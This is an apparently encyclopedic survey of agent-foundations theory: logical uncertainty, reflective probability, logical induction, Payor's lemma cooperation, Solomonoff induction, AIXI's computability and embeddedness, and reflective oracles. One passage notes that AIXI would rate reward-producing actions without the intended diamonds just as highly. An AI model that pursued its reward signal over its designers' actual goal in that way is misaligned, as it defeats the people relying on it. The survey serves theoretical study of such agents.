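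It seems reasonable to ask for more than coherence in the limit. As someone checks more even numbers above 2 and finds that each is a sum of two primes, they should become more confident that all of them are. So if "for every x, A(x)" is true, and a program can check A(x) for each x, then its probability should approach 1. According to the abstract that MIRI published, Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that any computable sequence of probabilities that meets this requirement, along with some plausible coherence conditions, gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …".

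Some true sentences of this form must have a limiting probability below 0.01. Suppose instead that every true one had a limiting probability of at least 0.01. If a sentence of this form is false, then for some x there is no suitable y. That fact is itself a true statement about all y, so its probability approaches 1, and the probability of the false sentence approaches 0. A program could then classify each sentence by answering "true" whenever the sentence's current probability is above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. Its answer might change finitely many times before settling on the right one. But computability theory shows that no program can classify all such sentences correctly, even if it is allowed these changes. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01.

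Bayesian updating causes problems even before the limit if a reasoner starts with computable probabilities for sentences and updates on each theorem it is shown. *An Untrollable Mathematician* notes that these probabilities cannot converge to one coherent distribution. Someone who chooses the order of the theorems can raise and lower the reasoner's belief in an unsettled statement as often as they like, without telling it anything false. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* attributes this to the fact that computable probabilities can't be coherent, so any statement A has some consequence B that the reasoner hasn't recognized. The reasoner gives some probability to A being true and B false. A proof of A → B eliminates that case and makes A less likely, while proofs of unrecognized consequences of ¬A make A more likely. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists this manipulation by treating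 the theorems as random draws from a fixed distribution.

### A probabilistic substitute for truth

An agent that thinks about its own future beliefs needs probabilities for sentences about its own probabilities, which again involves self-reference. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for its own language. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, replaces truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

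The language can be extended with a symbol P that stands for the reasoner's own probabilities. Ideally the reasoner would know these exactly, giving probability 1 to the sentence "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. No coherent assignment can do this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to "P(⌜S⌝) < 0.3". If P(S) < 0.3, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of S, so P(S) = 1. If P(S) ≥ 0.3, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore certain that S is false, so P(S) = 0. Each case contradicts its own assumption.

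Christiano and his coauthors changed the inequalities from ≤ to <. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b") = 1.

P(S) still can't be less than or greater than 0.3, for the same reasons as before. But it can now equal 0.3, because the principle no longer makes the reasoner certain of the exact value. The reasoner is certain that P(S) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every other such interval around 0.3. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, the reasoner assigns about a 30% probability to P(S) being very slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being very slightly above.

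The principle leaves the probabilities of other sentences undetermined. If H is equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) > 0.3", for example, P(H) can be 0, 0.3 or 1. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question about provability, since it shows that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem for sentences like H. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) takes a different approach and gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities.

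### Three fixed-point theorems

Tarski's theorem, Gödel's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem all use the same diagonal argument, which William Lawvere stated in general form in 1969. The version for sets uses a table with a row and a column for each member of a set A, and a member of a set B in every cell. If every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, a value b with g(b) = b. Applying g to every entry on the diagonal gives a function from A to B, which must appear as some row c. The entry in row c and column c is itself on the diagonal, so it equals g of itself and is a fixed point.

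Negation has no fixed point among the values true and false, so no table of truth values can contain every function as a row. Tarski's theorem follows from applying this to a table whose rows and columns are the formulas with one free variable, where the cell in row F and column E contains the truth value of F(⌜E⌝). Every property of formulas that arithmetic can define is a row of this table. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also define the property "E is false of its own code", whose row negates every entry on the diagonal. That row would have to negate its own diagonal entry, which is impossible, so arithmetic cannot define truth.

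A fixed point often does exist when probabilities replace truth values. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from the cube [0, 1]ⁿ to itself has one. In one dimension, the theorem holds because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. The sentence S corresponds to the function that equals 1 below 0.3 and 0 from 0.3 upward. This function isn't continuous, and it has no fixed point because it jumps over the diagonal at 0.3.

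Kakutani's theorem covers functions whose values are sets. Suppose F assigns each point x of the cube a nonempty set F(x) that is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Suppose also that the graph of F is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points. Then some x is a member of F(x). For S, one can fill in the jump by letting F(0.3) be the whole interval from 0 to 1, which makes 0.3 the fixed point.

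The existence proof for reflective probabilities does this for all sentences at once. Consider every coherent assignment for the extended language that gives the axioms probability 1. For each such assignment Q, let F(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of every sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" that is true of Q. The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold:

- F(Q) is nonempty, because the symbol P can stand for Q itself.
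- F(Q) is convex, because an average of two assignments that are both certain of a sentence is also certain of it.
- The graph is closed, because if Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Q′(φ) for every Q′ close enough to Q. With ≤ in place of <, this step fails.

An infinite-dimensional version of the theorem then gives an assignment P that belongs to F(P), as the reflection principle requires. The same theorem is used to prove that reflective oracles, covered in the next section, exist.

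The proof shows that such probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* adds that nobody had yet worked out whether the result avoids the Löbian obstacle. This early system of Christiano's falls into a version of the procrastination paradox.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that a program can compute and that become reasonable long before proofs are found. They collected seventeen requirements from earlier work, and their algorithm meets the first twelve. It does not guarantee certainty about true universal statements. The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that no computable method can guarantee this while avoiding unjustified certainty.

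The theory treats probabilities as prices. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the share's price on day n. A slow deductive process publishes theorems; on day n, for example, it might publish all those with PA proofs of at most n characters. Traders watch the prices and decide how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

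Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the theorem appears, and gains 50 cents a day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If a share of "the proof-searching agent never returns" costs 20 cents and a share of its negation costs 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are worth $10 whichever sentence is true.

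Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world is plausible if its assignment of truth values is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. This condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker may know things that the reasoner doesn't, but no efficient strategy can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

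*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, explains why this one condition has so many consequences. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that some efficient method can detect, a trader using that method could exploit them.

### How the algorithm finds each day's prices

Prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence can be equivalent to "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. The theory therefore requires the number of shares a trader buys to be a continuous function of the prices, so any trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between.

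We start with a single trader. Given any list of prices, we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. We replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

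A program can't always find this list exactly, but it can search for one that is close enough:

```
def prices(day):
    trader = combined_trader(day)
    for P in all_lists_of_rational_prices():
        if trader gains at most 2**(-day) dollars at P in every world:
            return P
```

Over all days together, the trader then gains less than $1.

The combined trader is built from all efficient traders. A program can list them and make a version of each with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, scaling down trades so that no version can lose more than its budget. The combined trader is the weighted sum of these versions, where the k-th trader's version with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), and only the first n traders are included on day n. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. That version's weighted profits would have no upper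 limit, while all the other versions together could lose at most $2, so the combined trader would make unlimited profits. But the prices keep its total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### Convergence and the digits of π

Other properties can be proved by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, suppose the price of φ kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader could buy one share below 40 cents, sell it above 60 cents, and repeat this forever. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never hold more than one share. The price of every sentence must therefore converge. Similar arguments prove that the limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

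The case of π shows what happens before the limit. Let φₙ be "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A grows so fast that nobody could compute these digits by day n. Assume that the digits look random to efficient traders: no efficient rule for choosing among the φₙ, even one that uses the market prices, selects sentences that are true more or less than 10% of the time in the long run. Now suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 9 cents on infinitely many days, and consider a trader with the following strategy:

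1. It buys shares of φₙ on day n if they cost less than 9 cents.
2. It never holds more than one share in total whose outcome is still open, which limits its risk.
3. The deductive process eventually settles every digit, so the trader can always go on to buy more.
4. By assumption, about one share in ten pays $1, so an average share costs less than 9 cents and returns 10.

The trader's profits grow without limit, which is impossible. A trader who sells at more than 11 cents rules out prices that stay too high, and the same arguments work for any other margin. So the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents. (The full proof replaces the sudden decisions to buy and sell with continuous ones.)

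If every φₙ is a theorem and an efficient program can list them, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. A logical inductor learns to expect one of these outputs from each new run long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. An agent needs this kind of confidence about a successor to satisfy the Vingean principle.

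The theorem on calibration guarantees that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion settles down in the long run. Such a proportion may not settle down even when the prices are right. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block make the same claim about one unpredictable digit, such as that it is even. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences so far will be true, and 50 cents will look too low.

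For any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA also assigns "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" a price on day n that approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for the stronger system ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until refuted would do as well on these statements, but a logical inductor also learns to assign low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

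The price of "PA is consistent", meaning that no proof of any length in PA reaches a contradiction, never approaches $1. If it did, a trader could profit by betting against the statement, because PA can't rule out the worlds where the statement is false. The same goes for "the proof-searching agent never returns". A logical inductor becomes confident that the agent won't return within any computable number of steps, but not that the agent will never return.

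### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Some of the priced sentences are about prices themselves. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents. This resembles how S got probability 0.3, except that here an algorithm computes the number. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence has to drop, and if you become confident that it's false, your confidence has to rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scan will show it below 80%.

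A logical inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to give later, so it never predicts that it will change its mind in a particular direction. The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If a logical inductor learned that it would later assign φ a probability above 95%, it would now assign φ at least about 95%, even if it had previously thought φ unlikely.

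This kind of self-trust is close to what Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that reasons in PA. The self-trust theorem avoids the conflict by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Suppose φ is equivalent to the statement that a logical inductor's later probability for φ will be below 0.5. Given that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, φ is false, and the inductor learns to give it a probability near 0. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5. So it trusts its later beliefs except where it can tell that they will be wrong. The theorem covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, not a successor with a different design or the actions a successor takes.

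### What the theory leaves open

Replacing a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers leaves it a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about any particular day. No program can compute, for every theorem and every margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible. One would search in parallel for a proof of the sentence and for an ε at which its price falls below 1 − ε after the computed day. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to less than 1.

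The algorithm is also impractically slow, since it tries lists of prices one by one, checking each against every relevant combination of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues never intended it for practical use. They suggested testing a simpler version on a narrow domain, with very fast traders and approximate prices found by standard optimization methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and doesn't usefully estimate how much computation a given task takes.

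A logical inductor doesn't select which statements to spend computation on, and someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct its computation there. It also doesn't specify how to act. Using its prices to make decisions requires probabilities for what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take, which a later section discusses.

### Bounded rationality and probabilistic cooperation

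*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. An agent faces a series of decision problems, such as betting on digits of π or playing a game against another agent. Efficiently computable hypotheses take the place of traders and promise rewards to an agent that follows them. A rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Testing matters because an agent usually learns only the outcome of the choice it made, whereas a market can price a sentence without acting on it.

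Oesterheld also proves a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play against each other. Folk theorems in game theory typically show that many different outcomes can be stable. If this one does too, being rational in this sense isn't enough to determine whether two agents cooperate.

Programs such as FairBot cooperate because of what they can prove. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds a proof, and Levine suggests that it could use the probability that logical induction currently gives to "my opponent cooperates". But if agents cooperate whenever this probability is high enough, they lose the guarantee that Löb's theorem gave. Suppose each player cooperates if and only if it gives the sentence E, "everyone cooperates", a probability of at least 90%. Then E resembles the sentence H above. It is consistent for everyone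 to be sure of E and cooperate, but also for everyone to be sure that E is false and defect.

Payor's lemma offers a way out. Demski hoped that it would extend to probabilistic belief, and under two assumptions it does. Let Bx mean "every player gives x a probability of at least 90%", and assume the following about the formal system:

- If it proves x, then it proves Bx.
- If it proves x → y, then it proves Bx → By.

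Then if the system proves B(Bx → x) → x, it also proves x. Payor's six-line proof still works with B in place of □. It uses distribution only to get from the tautology x → (Bx → x) to Bx → B(Bx → x), and the second assumption provides that step. The proof of Löb's theorem, by contrast, needs B(x → y) → (Bx → By) even when the system hasn't proved x → y. Probabilities violate this, because if x → y and x each have a probability of 90%, y may have only 80%.

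Now let each player cooperate if it assigns at least 90% probability to the sentence BE → E, meaning "if every player is at least 90% sure of E, then E is true". Together these policies imply B(BE → E) → E, so by Payor's lemma E is provable and everyone cooperates. For programs that search for proofs, the FairBot based on Payor's lemma behaved the same as the original. When players use probabilities instead, only the rule based on Payor's lemma rules out mutual defection.

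The two assumptions describe idealized players. A logical inductor can at first assign a low probability to a theorem, so it satisfies the assumptions only approximately and only after running for long enough. A version for real programs would have to account for these errors, much as Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem accounts for proof lengths.

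## Universal induction, uncomputability and reflective oracles

A logical inductor learns which mathematical statements to believe, but an agent also has to learn from its observations what kind of world it is in. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for this, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives the simpler ones more weight.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" exact. Fix a universal machine U, which can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits so that no program is the beginning of another. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

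K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

No program computes K. If one did, the following program would print a string of complexity above a million, although the program itself is far shorter than a million bits:

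```
def complicated_string():
    for x in all_strings():
        if K(x) > 1000000: return x
```

### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose we feed U random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average Σ w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν that a program can approximate from below, usually with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

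For example, suppose that "every bit is 1" takes 12 bits to describe and "the bits are fair coin flips" takes 8. Their weights are 2⁻¹² and 2⁻⁸, so the coin hypothesis starts out 16 times as likely. Each 1 that appears halves the weight of the coin hypothesis and leaves the other unchanged. The two are equal after four 1s. After ten, "every bit is 1" is 64 times as likely, and a predictor with only these two hypotheses gives about a 99% probability to another 1. The hypothesis "ten 1s, then 0s forever" fits the same data, but its program is longer because it has to contain the number ten. If that program takes 20 bits, the hypothesis has only 1/256 of the weight of "every bit is 1".

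If the data come from a computable distribution μ, then M(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x), because μ is one of the hypotheses in the average. This property, called dominance, limits how much worse M can do than a predictor that knows μ. If both are scored by the logarithm of the probability they assign to the observed data, M falls behind by at most about K(μ) bits in total, however long the sequence, so its predictions converge to those of μ.

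A predictor this good can't be computable. Given any computable predictor, a program can output, at each step, whichever bit the predictor assigns lower probability. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though it is computable. The best predictor for a class of hypotheses therefore tends to lie outside the class. This is a problem when the world contains such predictors, because the class may then have no hypothesis that describes the world correctly.

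The probabilities that M gives to the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Filtering out all such programs would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A probability distribution with this defect is called a semimeasure.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this method from prediction to action. At each step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. A hypothesis ν is now an environment, which gives probabilities for percepts when it receives actions as input. The agent's beliefs are the average

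ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m).

With m steps in total, AIXI chooses the action a_t that maximizes

Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m).

In other words, it considers every sequence of future percepts, assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step, and adds up the rewards weighted by their probabilities. If there is no last step, a discount factor keeps the total finite.

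### The arithmetical hierarchy

AIXI is uncomputable, but some uncomputable things are further out of reach than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by the quantifiers they need in front of a condition that a program can check:

- Σ₁: "there is an n such that …", for example "this program halts".
- Π₁: "for every n …", for example "this program never halts".
- Σ₂: "there is an m such that for every n …".
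- Π₂: "for every m there is an n such that …", for example "this program halts on every input".

Higher levels add more quantifier alternations. A question is Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ. The Δ₁ questions are the computable ones. The Δ₂ questions are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though there may be no computable way to tell when it has settled. Above Δ₂, this kind of approximation requires an oracle for the halting problem.

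Leike and Hutter placed Solomonoff's prior on this scale in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and AIXI in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). The table gives their results for an infinite horizon. The lower bounds on AIXI's difficulty hold for particular universal machines.

| | Level |
|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ₁, not computable |
| M's probability for the next bit | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
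| AIXI, original definition | Δ₄, at least as hard as any Π₂ question |
| AIXI, original definition, within ε of the best value | Δ₃, at least as hard as any Π₂ question |
| AIXI, revised definition | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, revised definition, within ε of the best value | Δ₂ |

An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs, but M's probability for the next bit is a ratio of two such numbers, so estimates of it can rise or fall. AIXI is harder to compute because it has to detect exact ties between actions and because its original definition assumes that percepts never stop coming. Leike and Hutter dropped that assumption and allowed an error of ε, which made the agent limit computable. They argue that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research.

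### A world that has no room for AIXI

AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues point out that when two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. The same reasoning excludes any world that contains the machine running AIXI.

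The agent therefore has no model of its own computation. Its hypotheses let the world respond to its actions but not to the process that selects them. A common example is the anvil problem, in which a direct approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because none of its hypotheses allows the agent to stop existing. Soares describes a negotiation with a mind reader who can inspect the agent's code. The agent might benefit from visibly committing itself by running a certain program internally, but AIXI can't represent that benefit because running the program isn't an action.

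AIXI's goals have a similar limitation, because it values a reward signal that arrives with its observations. Someone who wants it to make diamonds has to send rewards when diamonds appear, and AIXI rates any action that produces the same rewards without the diamonds just as highly.

Solving the problem of naturalized induction would require a set of possible worlds that contain the agent, a simplicity prior over those worlds, and a way to judge how well an agent inside one of them is learning. The most direct attempt is for the agent to treat its own actions as data. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a "joint AIXI" that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence.

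Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment where every percept repeats the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the agent's probability for the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by some margin. The construction goes back to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) and uses M's own predictions to choose the actions. The resulting sequence isn't computable, so no hypothesis predicts all of it, and M can't separate the predictable percepts from the unpredictable actions.

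Rescaling M's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an infinitely repeated game who begin with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes's rule and always play a best response to those beliefs. They proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

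A small class that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consists of strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class keeps defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon. Both responses are in the class. Adding TitForTat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, makes the class fail because it no longer always contains the best response.

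Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. Giving every agent a halting oracle doesn't solve this problem, because the best predictor of programs that use a halting oracle needs a stronger oracle, and so on up the hierarchy of oracles.

### How a reflective oracle works

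Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way out in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a rational number p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle has to follow these rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
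- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Now take a program that tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

```
def contrarian():
    if oracle("contrarian() returns 1 with probability > 1/2"):
        return 0
    return 1
```

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then the program returns 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so a = 1 and 1 − a = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − a is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so a = 0 and 1 − a = 1, another contradiction. So a must be 1/2. The oracle then answers at random and the program returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. Reflective probabilities handle the sentence "P(⌜S⌝) < 0.3" from the previous section in much the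 same way, and both existence proofs use Kakutani's theorem.

The third rule also covers programs that never return anything. By querying the oracle at different values of p, an agent can find the point where the answers change from yes to no and use it as the probability of a 1. Every program then defines a proper probability distribution, and the oracle's answers determine how the probability that the program runs forever is divided between 0 and 1.

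Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage k it looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the relevant programs for k steps using the table and rejects the table if the results violate the reflectivity conditions. Otherwise it tries to extend the table to question k + 1 and backtracks if no extension works. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, so every entry eventually converges.

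The existence of a limit-computable reflective oracle shows that reflective oracles can't decide the halting problem. A program that could decide it with this oracle's help could also compute the oracle's answers instead of asking for them. It could then deterministically do the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, which the definition of a reflective oracle rules out.

### Agents that can learn about each other

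The environments that programs with a given reflective oracle can generate form a class, and two facts about this class solve the grain-of-truth problem. The first is that the class contains a predictor that dominates every member, as M dominates the computable distributions. With ordinary programs, such a predictor falls outside the class of environments they can generate.

It also contains programs that act optimally. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, with expected values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. It can construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

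(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2,

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when α is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. When the actions are tied, the oracle can answer either way, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to detect a tie, which is one of the things that put AIXI so high in the hierarchy.

If the agents know the environment and one another's strategies, their optimal policies form a Nash equilibrium, even in situations that never arise in play. Agents that have to learn the environment may not reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a player's prior says that any departure from a fixed sequence of moves very probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as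 the fixed sequence earns something, the player never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is wrong. Two such players can forever repeat a pattern in which one wins two thirds of the rounds, which isn't an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a long stretch, and then draws again, so it explores enough to correct its prior. Leike and colleagues' main theorem is that if all agents use Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1. The policies can be limit computable, and the result holds for every computable multi-agent environment, even one the agents don't know in advance. The agents still don't learn what would happen in situations they never enter.

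### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2016 paper also stated that its class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove this. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium, without Thompson sampling. The earlier paper had assumed that the players know the others are Bayesian, which the new proof does not require.

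In matching pennies with strong discounting, these players end up choosing each side about half the time. A Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer a random choice, but the randomness comes from the oracle, which may randomize when both actions have exactly the same value.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that learning of this kind must fail if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, because exact ties then have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can complete non-halting programs in a way that makes the values exactly equal. The proof therefore needs an oracle that balances the players' beliefs perfectly, and all players must share it. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for people, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture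 or parts of a single mind.

They also apply the result to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts both and plans only one action ahead. Reflective oracles provide a class of policies for the agent to consider that includes its resulting policy; the original paper assumed such a class but didn't construct one.

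Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor also learns the pattern that the original failed to learn, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. The proof compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. This hypothesis refers to the predictor but is still in the reflective class, so dominance limits the predictor's total disadvantage relative to it. The two do equally well on odd bits, so any disadvantage comes from the even bits, where the hypothesis is always right. The total disadvantage can stay finite only if the predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1.

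The theorem also covers rules that only limit a probability. If a rule with a description of K bits keeps the chance of a 1 within some interval at each step, and d_t is the distance between the prediction and that interval, then

2 · E[Σ d_t²] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

for some constant C. For the original predictor with its probabilities rescaled, nobody knows whether it learns patterns that involve chance.

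*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a framework in which an agent's hypotheses include other universal agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the framework as addressing AIXI's inability to see itself as part of its environment or to consider other agents like itself. Reflective agents still have unlimited computation time, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how such an agent would view self-improvement.

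### Utility functions, death and ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over entire histories of actions and percepts. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that the distant future matters less and less. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. Waiting one more step is always better, much as in the procrastination paradox.

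Using a more general utility function also requires deciding how to interpret hypotheses that stop producing percepts. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what happens next, in which case a cautious agent assumes the worst continuation.

The choice can change what the agent does. In an example from the paper, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the payment. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If ending means death and no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst possible reward at each later step is 1, the lower of the two payments, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

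Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an actual chance of death. Treating it as ignorance also lets a program approximate the value from below in some cases where treating it as death doesn't. But they don't think this alone justifies pessimism. Their utility functions still apply to histories of actions and percepts, so specifying a goal about diamonds is as hard as before.

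### The case against AIXI, and some replies

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, thinks the theory of AIXI should be the central framework for agent foundations. Wyeth replied to its critics in a January 2025 post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. Wyeth originally promised in the post to rebut nearly all criticisms, but has since called that a "drastic overstatement". Wyeth now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough.

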